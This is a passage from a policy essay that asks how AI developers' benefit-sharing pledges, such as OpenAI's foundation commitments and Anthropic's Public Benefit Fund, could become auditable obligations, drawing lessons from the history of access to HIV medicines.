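# Turning AI Developers' Benefit-Sharing Promises into Auditable Obligations: Lessons from Access to Medicines

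## Why medicines are compared with AI

AI benefit-sharing means giving people or countries outside an AI company and its customers a share of what the technology yields. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability, have promised to do this. Most of their statements are pledges, which are public promises that nobody outside the company can yet enforce. An auditable obligation would be a duty precise enough for an outsider to check, with a consequence for failing to meet it.

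From the late 1990s, campaigners and governments put similar pressure on drug companies to get medicines to low- and middle-income countries (those the World Bank places below its high-income line, with average income of $14,005 a head or less in 2023). That pressure led to licences, price schemes, company rankings and purchasing funds, which people who work on AI have started to look to as models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a public-private body to widen access to advanced AI. Its precedents were Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Global Fund, which pays for the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria there. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) includes patent pools for AI techniques among its proposals, on the grounds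 that pooling patents helped life-saving medicines reach more people.

### The access problem in medicines

Discovering and testing a new medicine is expensive. Most candidates fail, some only after long trials on patients, and estimates of the average cost per approved drug range from a few hundred million dollars to well over two billion, depending largely on how the analyst counts failures and the cost of capital. Making the drug afterwards is often cheap, and for many pills the marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, is a matter of cents. If anyone could copy the pill, its price would fall towards marginal cost and the company that paid for the trials would struggle to recover its money. A patent prevents this by letting its holder stop others from making the product, normally for twenty years from filing. Once the patent expires, other companies can sell copies, known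 as generics, and the price usually drops.

Suppose a company has spent $1 billion developing a drug that costs $1 a course to make. A million patients in rich countries can pay $2,000 each, mostly through insurers, and ten million in poor countries can pay $20. If the company must set one world price, it will choose $2,000, which brings in $2 billion, over $20, which brings in $220 million and doesn't cover the cost of development. Ten million people then go without the drug, though each could pay twenty times what it costs to make, and the company forgoes the $190 million it could have earned by charging them a separate price. The problem looked solvable because supplying poorer countries need not reduce the income that pays for research, provided the cheap pills stay in those countries.

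Patents and prices are only some of the barriers to getting medicines. In November 2026 the Access to Medicine Foundation, a non-profit that ranks drug companies, called access to insulin and to the newer GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity "the real equity test". Insulin is a century old, but a small number of manufacturers, the need for cold storage and weak health services also keep it from patients.

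### The same problem in AI

Training a frontier model, like running drug trials, requires a large investment before the first sale. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites estimates of $78 million for the computing power that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long superseded, and a forecast of $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. Each additional answer from the finished model costs very little by comparison. Even so, the price to users can be unaffordable. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through an API, which lets other software send it requests, cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly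 output per person in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast since.

Developers prevent competitors from copying their models mostly through secrecy. Customers send requests to the developer's computers but never receive the model itself, and developers rarely publish enough for anyone to repeat the training. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) illustrates the harm secrecy can do with the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London. They invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations, while women and children died in births that the instrument could have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, patented the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let every other carmaker use it free.

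A patent is public and expires, and a government can override it by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets others make the product without the patent holder's consent. Such a licence would be little use to a manufacturer that had never seen an invention kept secret, or to a company that lacked an AI model's trained parameters. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run their parameters. Dennis and colleagues report hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's Llama 2 across more than 150 countries.

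One advantage of hosting is that it makes promises easier to check, because an AI developer can log every request, while a drug company loses track of its pills somewhere between the port and the clinic.

### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing as any effort to speed up or support other countries' access to AI's benefits, and they sort the options by what is transferred.

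| Form | What changes hands | Where it helps most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of profits, tax revenue or dividends | Recipients choose what to spend it on | Shareholders and voters resist; donors must decide who receives it |
| Access to models | Free or cheaper use of applications and APIs; open-weight models | Local services and businesses, without the cost of training a model | Misuse; running costs; poor electricity and internet |
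| Resources | Computing power, skills, data, knowledge of training methods | Countries that want to build their own AI | Security fears; one resource is of limited use without the others |

The GovAI survey finds three motives behind calls to share the benefits of AI. One is economic growth and development in poorer countries. Another is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop and regulate technology on its own terms. The third is geopolitical, since states with leading AI companies may share benefits to win allies, expand their companies' markets or draw other countries into safety agreements. A form of sharing that serves one motive may not serve another. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the survey, point out that money is the most flexible benefit to receive but may do nothing for a country that wants a say in how AI develops. A country that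 comes to rely on a hosted model may lose some of its independence, because the supplier can threaten to withdraw access.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford (2025), defines benefit-sharing differently, as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It responds to the concern that current development could exclude billions of people, especially in what the paper calls Global Majority countries, roughly those outside the rich West. A verifier, the independent person or body that checks whether a company met its duty, would reach different totals under the two definitions. For example, Dennis and colleagues discuss the US Export-Import Bank, which authorised nearly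 $8 million between 2020 and 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. Such loans can count under their definition, but under the Oxford definition someone would first have to show that the terms were fair.

### The argument for borrowing from medicines

Advocates seldom set the reasoning out in full. It needs five premises:

1. Markets alone will leave poorer countries short of AI's gains.
2. AI companies have promised to correct this.
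3. Companies and governments tend to under-deliver on promises that nobody checks.
4. Some tools improved delivery in medicines.
5. What made those tools work is present in AI.

If all five hold, adapting the tools should get more of the promised benefits delivered.

Premise 1, about markets, faces the serious objection that cheap consumer AI is already spreading fast without auditable benefit-sharing obligations. ChatGPT reached roughly a tenth of the world's adults within 32 months, faster than any earlier consumer technology, according to a World Bank blog. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa, Asia and the least developed countries, where people can use a free or low-cost plan. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users by August and describes the adoption gap as closing.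 Dennis and colleagues list this objection, redundancy, first among their five challenges to benefit-sharing.

A country that starts low can have faster relative growth and still fall further behind, though. If one country goes from 1% of people using AI to 4% and another goes from 20% to 40%, the first has quadrupled its usage and the second has only doubled it, but the gap between them has grown from 19 points to 36. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which covers generative AI products generally and draws on the company's own usage data, reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North use them, compared with 15.4% in the South. The gap grew from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026. In the latest period, even relative growth was slower in the South, at about 9% compared with 11% in the North. OpenAI's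 August evidence of catching up consists largely of changes in countries' rank, and none of the three that rose most (Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica) is a low-income country.

Poor infrastructure explains some of this. Microsoft puts internet access at 90% in the North and 66% in the South. But use also differs by income among people who are already online. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimates that in April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These estimates are based on website traffic, which misses much use through apps and other software, so the levels are less certain than the ordering. Income also explains only part of the difference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that 1%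 higher output per person was associated with 0.7% higher use of Claude, but *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalyses the company's data and finds that income does not explain adoption well among middle-income countries.

Usage is also a poor measure of benefit. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) describes developers in Ghana or Mozambique who have little local data and no tests designed for their patients, because most health AI draws on data from rich countries. The organisation runs a programme to fix this, so it has an interest in presenting the problem this way, but a free chatbot is plainly not a tested clinical tool. Free plans also may not last. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the developers offering them are keeping prices low to attract users before seeking profits.

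Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Companies will offer basic chat widely for their own reasons, but they will probably do much less to serve the poorest countries and heavy users who cannot pay, or to provide tools that fit local needs. A pledge to reach a certain number of free users could commit a company to something it would have done anyway. To check this, a verifier needs an estimate of what the company would supply for commercial reasons alone, which usage figures by country cannot provide.

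AI developers have promised to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI's charter opens with "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind's mission is to make sure that AI benefits everyone. Whether such statements commit a company to anything depends on their exact wording.

The usual example for premise 3 is foreign aid. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. The OECD publishes each donor's figure every year, so anyone can check the promise, yet most governments miss the target because they face little penalty. The example therefore supports a slightly different lesson from the one people draw, which is that checking may achieve nothing without consequences. A comparison of what drug companies promised with what they delivered, with and without an outside verifier,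 would be better evidence.

There is little AI literature on premise 4. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asserts in a single sentence that patent pooling has succeeded. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more pessimistic, writing in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that benefit-sharing in global health "tends to fall short of advancing equity". Their example is an exchange in which countries give researchers access to genetic resources but rarely receive the resulting pandemic products. This is evidence against that type of exchange, but much weaker evidence against a licence to make HIV drugs. Judging whether a tool such as patent pooling works requires data on prices, patients treated and years of delay, compared with a credible estimate of what would have happened without it.

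Premise 5 is the most likely to fail. Even if the other four hold, a tool may depend on something AI lacks, such as a factory able to copy the product or a patent that a government can threaten to override. Testing the premise requires checking each tool separately, although some differences between medicines and AI affect all of them.

### Where AI differs from medicines

A good medicine stays useful for decades, so a licence that arrives five years late still saves lives. AI products become outdated within months. Microsoft's report lists three successive versions of OpenAI's Codex coding model between November 2025 and February 2026. A promise to supply a named model would soon oblige the company to supply an obsolete one, so a sound promise would have to specify how far recipients' access may lag behind that of paying customers. Bill Gates said more broadly in Rwanda in July 2026 that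 bringing AI to Africa only after richer nations have benefited would deepen health inequalities (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026).

Every request to a hosted AI model uses chips and electricity, so free access costs the company money for as long as it lasts, and the company can reduce or end it overnight. By contrast, a donor who ships a course of pills has finished paying for it, and nobody can take the pills back. A pledge of free access to AI therefore needs to state how long the access will last and how much use it covers. Releasing a model's weights openly removes the risk of withdrawal, but someone must still pay for the computers that run it.

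Wider use of a medicine can do harm, as with antibiotic resistance, but some AI models carry a risk of deliberate misuse that a generic heart drug does not. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to capable models could aid cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, and that developers cannot practically recall a model once they have released its weights. Ho and colleagues expected the same risks to limit what their access body could distribute. Safety can be a legitimate reason for a developer to withhold a model, but it can also be an excuse, so someone outside the company would have to judge each case. Narrow tools for farming or health care raise fewer safety concerns than general-purpose models do.

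Need is harder to define for AI than for a disease. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have the clearest claim to a technology when it is the only way to secure a human right, as certain medicines are in an epidemic. They concede that AI does not yet meet that condition in most ordinary uses, though they also argue for sharing it on the grounds of global justice and the shared origins of knowledge. A health ministry can compare the number of people on HIV treatment with the number infected. Nobody has an equivalent total for AI, so a company that counts the people it serves cannot show what share of the need it has met unless its promise names a group that someone can count, such as nurses in rural clinics or pupils in public schools.

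## What AI developers have promised and what would make a promise checkable

A company's statement about sharing the benefits of AI can be an aspiration, a pledge, a contract or a legal duty, and the differences matter most when the company does nothing. If a company announces that nurses everywhere should benefit from AI, it has stated an aspiration, which no particular act or failure would break. If it announces that it will give 10,000 nurses in Malawi free use of its best model until 2030, it has made a pledge. Journalists can embarrass the company for backing out, but a court will rarely enforce a pledge made only in a press release.

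If the company then signs an agreement with Malawi's health ministry on the same terms, and the ministry gives something in return, such as help with testing, the agreement is a contract. The ministry can sue if the accounts never arrive. The nurses usually can't, since courts generally let only the parties enforce a contract unless its text gives others that right. A legal duty comes from a statute, a regulator or a court, and a public authority can often enforce it. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with state attorneys general have features of both a contract and a legal duty.

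A promise can bind a company and still be impossible to check. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could argue that it had struck this balance whether it gave away half the company or nothing. The blogger Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, describes the legal form as prescribing "a balancing act, not an outcome". By contrast, the United Nations aid target is easy to check but unenforceable.

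### A seven-part test

An outsider who wants to check a promise needs answers to seven questions:

1. Who owes it?
2. How much do they owe?
3. To whom?
4. By when?
5. What evidence will show whether they delivered?
6. Who, independent of the company, will check that evidence?
7. What happens if they fall short?

A promise can be checkable without any answer on consequences, but it becomes an auditable obligation only when it has one.

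The Malawi pledge names the company, the number, the nurses and the date, but it leaves plenty of room for argument over evidence. The company could count an account that a nurse opened once and never used, and only the company would see the logs. The wording of amounts also matters. "At least 2%" sets a minimum, but a company that promises "up to 2%" can keep its word by giving nothing. A promise must also state what a percentage is a percentage of, because for a company that is losing money, 5% of revenue may be a large sum while 5% of profit is zero.

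Passing the test doesn't make a promise valuable. A developer could pass it by promising one school in Nairobi ten laptops by Friday, hiring an auditor to count them and agreeing to a fine for each one missing. Precision also has drawbacks. A company that must publish an exact target will tend to pick one it is sure to hit, and a new fund that names its recipients before studying the need may choose badly. The risk of choosing badly is a fair reason to leave the recipients open for a while, though the company could still give the date by which it will name them.

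The table applies the test to the main promises. Anthropic's fund has two rows because putting shares into the fund and paying money out of it are separate promises.

| Promise | Who owes it | How much | To whom | By when | Evidence | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | OpenAI | No amount | Humanity | No date | None specified | Nobody named | None stated |
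| $25 billion commitment (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Two causes | No date | Grant announcements and tax returns | Nobody named | None stated |
| $1 billion plan (March 2026) | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Four programme areas | About March 2027 | Grant announcements and tax returns | Nobody named | None stated |
| Anthropic puts shares into its fund (October 2026) | Anthropic | 5%, then up to 2% at each step | A company Anthropic owns | 5% done by 19 November 2026; later steps optional | Securities filings and share prices | Nobody named | Investors can sue over false filings; none for skipping a step |
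| Anthropic's fund pays out (October 2026) | Anthropic's board, later four managers | No amount | Possibly nonprofits or "specific populations" | No date | A report by the company, still to come | Nobody named | None stated |
| AI in people's own languages (September 2026) | 60 signatories together | 3.4 billion people | Speakers of underrepresented languages | September 2031 | Benchmarks, still to come | Undecided | None stated |
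| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | The companies that signed | None reported | People in general | None reported | None reported | None reported | Unclear |

### OpenAI's charter and its foundation's money

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory with little to share except papers and code. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using any influence over such systems for the benefit of all, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, and that person can normally sue if the fiduciary doesn't, but humanity has no standing to sue.

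The Charter contains one condition that an outsider could try to test, but it concerns safety. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building such a system first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The Charter contains nothing as specific about sharing benefits.

Promises of specific amounts came much later. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation that left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business and with a stake that OpenAI valued at $130 billion. The Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the challenges that more capable AI brings. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, notes that the commitment had no time frame.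 Nobody could therefore show that the Foundation had broken it, because the Foundation could always reply that the rest of the money was still to come.

A more checkable plan followed on 24 March 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the chair of the Foundation's board, wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. That gives a verifier a minimum amount and, in effect, a deadline of March 2027. But an expectation is weaker than a promise, and "invest" can cover more than grants. Beaty reported the plan as a pledge "to grant out" the money, but under Taylor's wording the Foundation could arguably count a stake in a biotechnology company, even if it later sold that stake at a profit.

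Taylor also counts part of the $1 billion towards the $25 billion, so adding the two figures overstates the total. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to meet, although Taylor describes the first year as a period of rapid growth and the pace may rise.

The OpenAI Foundation kept one smaller promise in full within about nine months. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it launched the fund with $50 million in September 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups that December (about $195,000 each on average), and awarded the remaining $9.5 million in 2026. It then committed another $50 million for 2026, which is 5% of the $1 billion plan. Promises like this are easy to check because a journalist can call the recipients and ask whether the money arrived.

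All 208 groups are in the United States, as are the organisations named in the second round, including a text-message service for low-income patients and a journalism institute that will train local reporters. Some of the work could help people elsewhere. Every Cure, one of the grantees, looks for new uses for existing medicines, and Taylor's plan includes open health data and underfunded diseases that kill many people. But neither Taylor nor Beaty mentions setting aside any of the money for low- and middle-income countries, so the Foundation could spend all $25 billion in rich countries and still keep its promise.

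A verifier who wanted evidence beyond the nonprofit's own announcements would have to rely on its tax returns. These show grants of only $7.6 million in 2024, so the planned increase is steep. They also show expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, but that probably reflects the research work moving into OpenAI's new for-profit arm more than any cut in charity. The returns also arrive late, and in March 2026 the latest one covered 2024. Because each return covers a whole tax year, it can't isolate what the Foundation spent between one March and the next. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told Beaty that the forms are also poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI's products serve humanity, which he considers as important as the money.

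In April 2026, OpenAI also proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to the public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, list the fund among the ways developers say they might share their wealth. But it is a policy proposal, and OpenAI would owe nothing under it unless a government adopted it or OpenAI chose to contribute.

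### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a fund that would own part of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised the fund 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The fund would receive another 2%, "at the board's discretion", for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic had not yet disclosed that baseline, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

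The final prospectus, filed on 19 November, filled this gap and several others. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report on the filing, states that Anthropic had by then put 846,840,960 shares into the fund, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. The transfer implies that stockholders had approved it, though neither this report nor Vonk mentions a vote.

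The baseline is $83, the price at which Anthropic (2026) closed its share sale on 20 November. The first threshold is 50% higher, at $124.50, and each later threshold is 50% above the one before. The shares must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and their average closing price over the ten trading days before any contribution must also be above it. Anyone with the share prices can check whether Anthropic has passed this test, but passing it creates no duty to contribute, because the board may then give up to 2% or nothing.

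Even for the completed transfer, the percentage depends on which share total is used. 日本時事新聞 explains that the 5% refers to the fully diluted share count at the end of June 2026, which counts convertible notes and similar claims as if they had already become shares. Vonk puts the fund's holding at 6.5% of all stock, probably because that figure leaves out shares that don't exist yet. Both numbers can be correct, so a company that had promised only "5%" could choose whichever total suited it.

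Anthropic has also said publicly that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for only 5 percentage points of this. The rest comes from the seven co-founders, who have each promised to donate 80% of their holdings, and from employees, whose donations the company matches with new shares. About half of employees take part, and matching their donations cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of its operating expenses. But much of the 20% depends on the founders' promises, which the prospectus describes as voluntary and revocable, with the timing, amounts and recipients left to each founder.

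So far the fund's own shares have moved only from Anthropic to its wholly owned subsidiary. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is help for workers whose livelihoods AI disrupts, a problem to which Anthropic has separately committed $200 million. Anthropic gives no amounts or dates for the fund's possible spending and does not single out poorer countries. In May its president, Daniela Amodei, expressed an aspiration when she told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to help ensure that "everyone around the world" shares in AI's prosperity.

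Anthropic had not adopted governance rules for the fund when it filed the final prospectus. Until it does, its board decides on payments. Named managers will then take over those decisions, initially Daniela Amodei, chief executive Dario Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and knows the medicines field well. He also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its board. He would therefore help run the fund while helping to choose the directors who decide how many more shares it gets. None of the four managers could act as the fund's verifier.

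Securities filings are the best available evidence for any of these promises, because a company that misleads investors can face expensive lawsuits. But those lawsuits protect investors, who may prefer a fund that gives away less. The prospectus warns them that decisions for the public benefit could reduce revenue and earnings in some periods. Shareholders who wanted faster payments would have little power to insist, since the co-founders' own company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and the fund's shares carry almost no voting rights.

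Pollard and Grantham-Philips collected reactions within two days of the announcement, before the final prospectus came out. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games" and of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". His complaint about control still stands, but the one about disclosure is weaker now that the company has published the baseline and the managers' names. Mittendorf described the announcement as an intention to do something later "rather than an act now". Anthropic has since transferred the shares, but the commitment is still, as he put it, to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals".

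Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was friendlier. He welcomed the money and recommended giving it to effective existing nonprofits, but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that business skill would make them wise philanthropists. He also found the plan too abstract to discuss in detail and said he would wait for evidence before getting excited.

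### A foundation or a company

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC), a private company that can pursue any lawful purpose. It said it chose this form over a charity for "adjustability between different forms of giving". Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that Silicon Valley donors such as Mark Zuckerberg have also used LLCs, whereas Bill Gates and Michael Dell set up private foundations a generation earlier. American law treats LLCs and private foundations very differently.

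| | Private foundation | Wholly owned LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% of its endowment a year | None |
| Public reporting | A yearly public return that lists grants | No such return |
| Payments to individuals | Only for charitable purposes | Whatever the owner chooses |
| Politics | The law bars campaign spending and penalises lobbying | Allowed, though Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for either |
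| Tax relief | Available, within limits, when the donor gives to the foundation | Only once the shares reach a public charity |

The LLC's flexibility could be useful for a programme of cash transfers to displaced workers, which might need to make payouts to individuals that, as Mittendorf points out, an LLC can make and a charity could not. He adds that such spending falls into a "gray area", because outsiders can't easily tell how the public benefits when the money doesn't go to charities. Another advantage of the LLC is that Anthropic gets no tax deduction for leaving shares in the fund, so it has some incentive to pass them on.

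As an LLC, the fund has no deadline for giving money away and can hold its shares indefinitely. If the 5% rule applied to its $70.3 billion, it would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year. Waiting might leave the fund with more to give if the shares rise, or less if they fall, but it would do nothing for people who need help in the meantime.

The payout rule is a good example of an auditable obligation. It sets an amount and a deadline, the tax authority can check compliance using the foundation's public return, and a foundation that pays out too little owes a penalty tax. The rule's weakness is that a foundation could meet it entirely with grants to American universities, so a duty to share AI's benefits with poorer countries would need an extra clause specifying where the money goes.

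The 5% rule may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, because OpenAI's nonprofit has in past years filed its tax returns as a public charity, a category the rule doesn't cover. If the rule did apply to a stake worth $130 billion, the foundation would have to distribute about $6.5 billion a year, more than six times the minimum in its March plan.

Anthropic could copy the useful rules without changing the fund's legal form. It has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, along with a public-benefit report on its progress. The governance rules could include a minimum yearly payout and a public list of grants. But the company could later drop these rules unless an outside party can enforce them.

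### Promises that companies made together

The most specific promise about people, rather than money, came from a coalition of 60 organisations on 21 September 2026. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages today's AI models cover poorly to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The goal has a number, a deadline and a broadly identifiable group of beneficiaries, many of whom live in low- and middle-income countries.

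It is much weaker on what each signatory must do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia signed alongside government ministries, universities, UNICEF and an archbishop. Each will contribute "according to their respective expertise and capabilities". If the tools work for only 2 billion people by September 2031, each signatory could blame the other 59. OpenAI takes part through its Foundation, but the company that builds its models is not a signatory. Outsiders could hold a developer to its promise if it committed to named languages, with its own deadline for each.

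One of the coalition's four areas of work is "tracking progress honestly", through assessments and benchmarks that measure gains against the goal. However, a model's score in Wolof won't show whether a Wolof speaker can use the model. The signatories have given themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure and governance, so they could still appoint a verifier. The World Bank and UNICEF have long experience of measuring this kind of progress, but both signed the commitment, so they would be judging their own work.

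The Dumfries House Principles, which developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed in early December 2026, are closer to the OpenAI Charter. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted them. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that the ten principles aim to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves humans. The companies pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Fairness is one of the themes, but LaCasse mentions no sum of money, group of beneficiaries or date, and says it is unclear how binding the principles are.

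Developers have accepted firmer terms on safety. In September 2026, major AI companies agreed a set of safety commitments with the White House, and by early December its AI task force and the companies had settled deadlines for four of them. LaCasse reports that the companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. These terms specify who must do what and by when, and partly indicate who will check. It is still unknown what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

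## What forced drug companies to act

Leverage over a company is what it would lose by refusing a request. In early 2000, a drug company that refused to provide cheaper HIV medicines lost very little, because it had few paying customers in poor countries and most of those countries had no other supplier. By the end of 2001, a company that refused could lose sales to Indian competitors, its exclusive rights in some countries, and considerable public respect.

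The medicines are antiretrovirals, which stop HIV from multiplying. Doctors began combining three of them in 1996, and deaths among treated patients fell by about 70%. But a year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000, and only one in a thousand Africans with HIV received it, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). Two of its four authors worked for the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges licences for generic manufacturers, so they had an interest in arguing for generics.

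### The companies' own discounts

In May 2000, Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Roche launched the Accelerating Access Initiative with five international bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Each interested government drew up a treatment plan with UN help and then negotiated with each company separately. The partners promised to reach "significantly greater numbers of people in need" but set no number or date. Their founding principles also called for protecting patents.

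According to WHO's *Accelerating Access Initiative* (2002), a progress report, some of the drugs cost 10–20% as much in the least developed countries as in rich ones. By December 2001, about 27,000 people had gained treatment in the 19 countries that had signed supply agreements, almost ten times as many as before. Around 6 million people in developing countries needed treatment, so even if the scheme accounted for all 27,000, it had reached less than 0.5% of those in need.

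Price was still part of the problem, since a year of treatment cost more than yearly output per person in many of the poorest countries. Only six of the 19 governments could pay for it in full. Clinics also lacked tests and trained staff, and the country-by-country negotiations were slow. WHO admitted that nobody had yet set up a system for collecting data on the scheme's performance.

The campaign group Act Up-Paris (2002) said the scheme had helped 0.1% of people with AIDS and accused the companies of using it to protect their monopolies. WHO, which was a partner in the scheme and so not neutral, replied in effect that the supply agreements left countries free to buy generics. It also argued that the discounts had persuaded donors that treating poor people was possible.

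### Cipla's offer

India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so its manufacturers could legally copy drugs that other countries protected. In early 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year. 't Hoen and colleagues report that the lowest price any originator company had announced for the same drugs was about $1,000. Countries had to negotiate for that price one by one, whereas Cipla made its offer publicly to all of them.

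Indian companies could also put all three drugs into one pill, which was easier to take and to ship. In rich countries, three different companies held the patents on those drugs, and patients had to wait until 2006 for a pill that combined different companies' HIV medicines.

*A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) used 17,646 donor-funded purchases in 115 countries to trace what happened next. The table combines its figures with the earlier prices to show how many people a budget of $1 million could treat if it were spent only on drugs.

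| When | Offer | Price per patient per year | People treated for $1 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Originators' usual price | $10,000–15,000 | 67–100 | 't Hoen and colleagues |
| Early 2001 | Lowest price an originator had announced | About $1,000 | 1,000 | 't Hoen and colleagues |
| Early 2001 | Cipla | $350 | 2,860 | 't Hoen and colleagues |
| 2003 | Indian generics | $414 | 2,420 | Waning and colleagues |
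| 2008 | Indian generics | $74 | 13,500 | Waning and colleagues |
| 2008 | Originators' reduced prices for poorer countries | $331–570 | 1,750–3,020 | Waning and colleagues |

The 2003 figure looks higher than Cipla's offer mainly because it is in 2008 dollars. From 2006 on, Indian generics made up more than 80% of the volume donors bought.

This leverage depended heavily on the patent law of one country, India. Once India had to grant patents on new medicines, its companies could no longer copy every new drug freely. In 2008, the Indian versions of newly recommended treatments cost $246 to $309 a year, three to four times as much as the older combination. Some of the ingredients in these newer treatments had wider patent protection.

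### The lawsuit against South Africa

In February 1998, about 40 drug companies and their trade association sued Nelson Mandela's government in South Africa to block a 1997 law intended to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. Accounts differ on the exact number. GCIS's *DRUG COMPANIES WITHDRAW CASE AGAINST SA GOVERNMENT* (2001), a government statement issued when the case ended, listed 38 companies and the association, which probably explains the usual figure of 39.

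At first, the pressure was on South Africa. The United States withheld trade benefits and threatened sanctions, according to *1998 big pharma versus nelson mandela*, by the Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. By early 2001, the pressure had shifted to the drug companies. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African movement of people with HIV and their supporters, won permission to join the case and made it about access to AIDS drugs. During the hearing, Cipla decided to apply for a compulsory licence to supply South Africa, i-Base reported.

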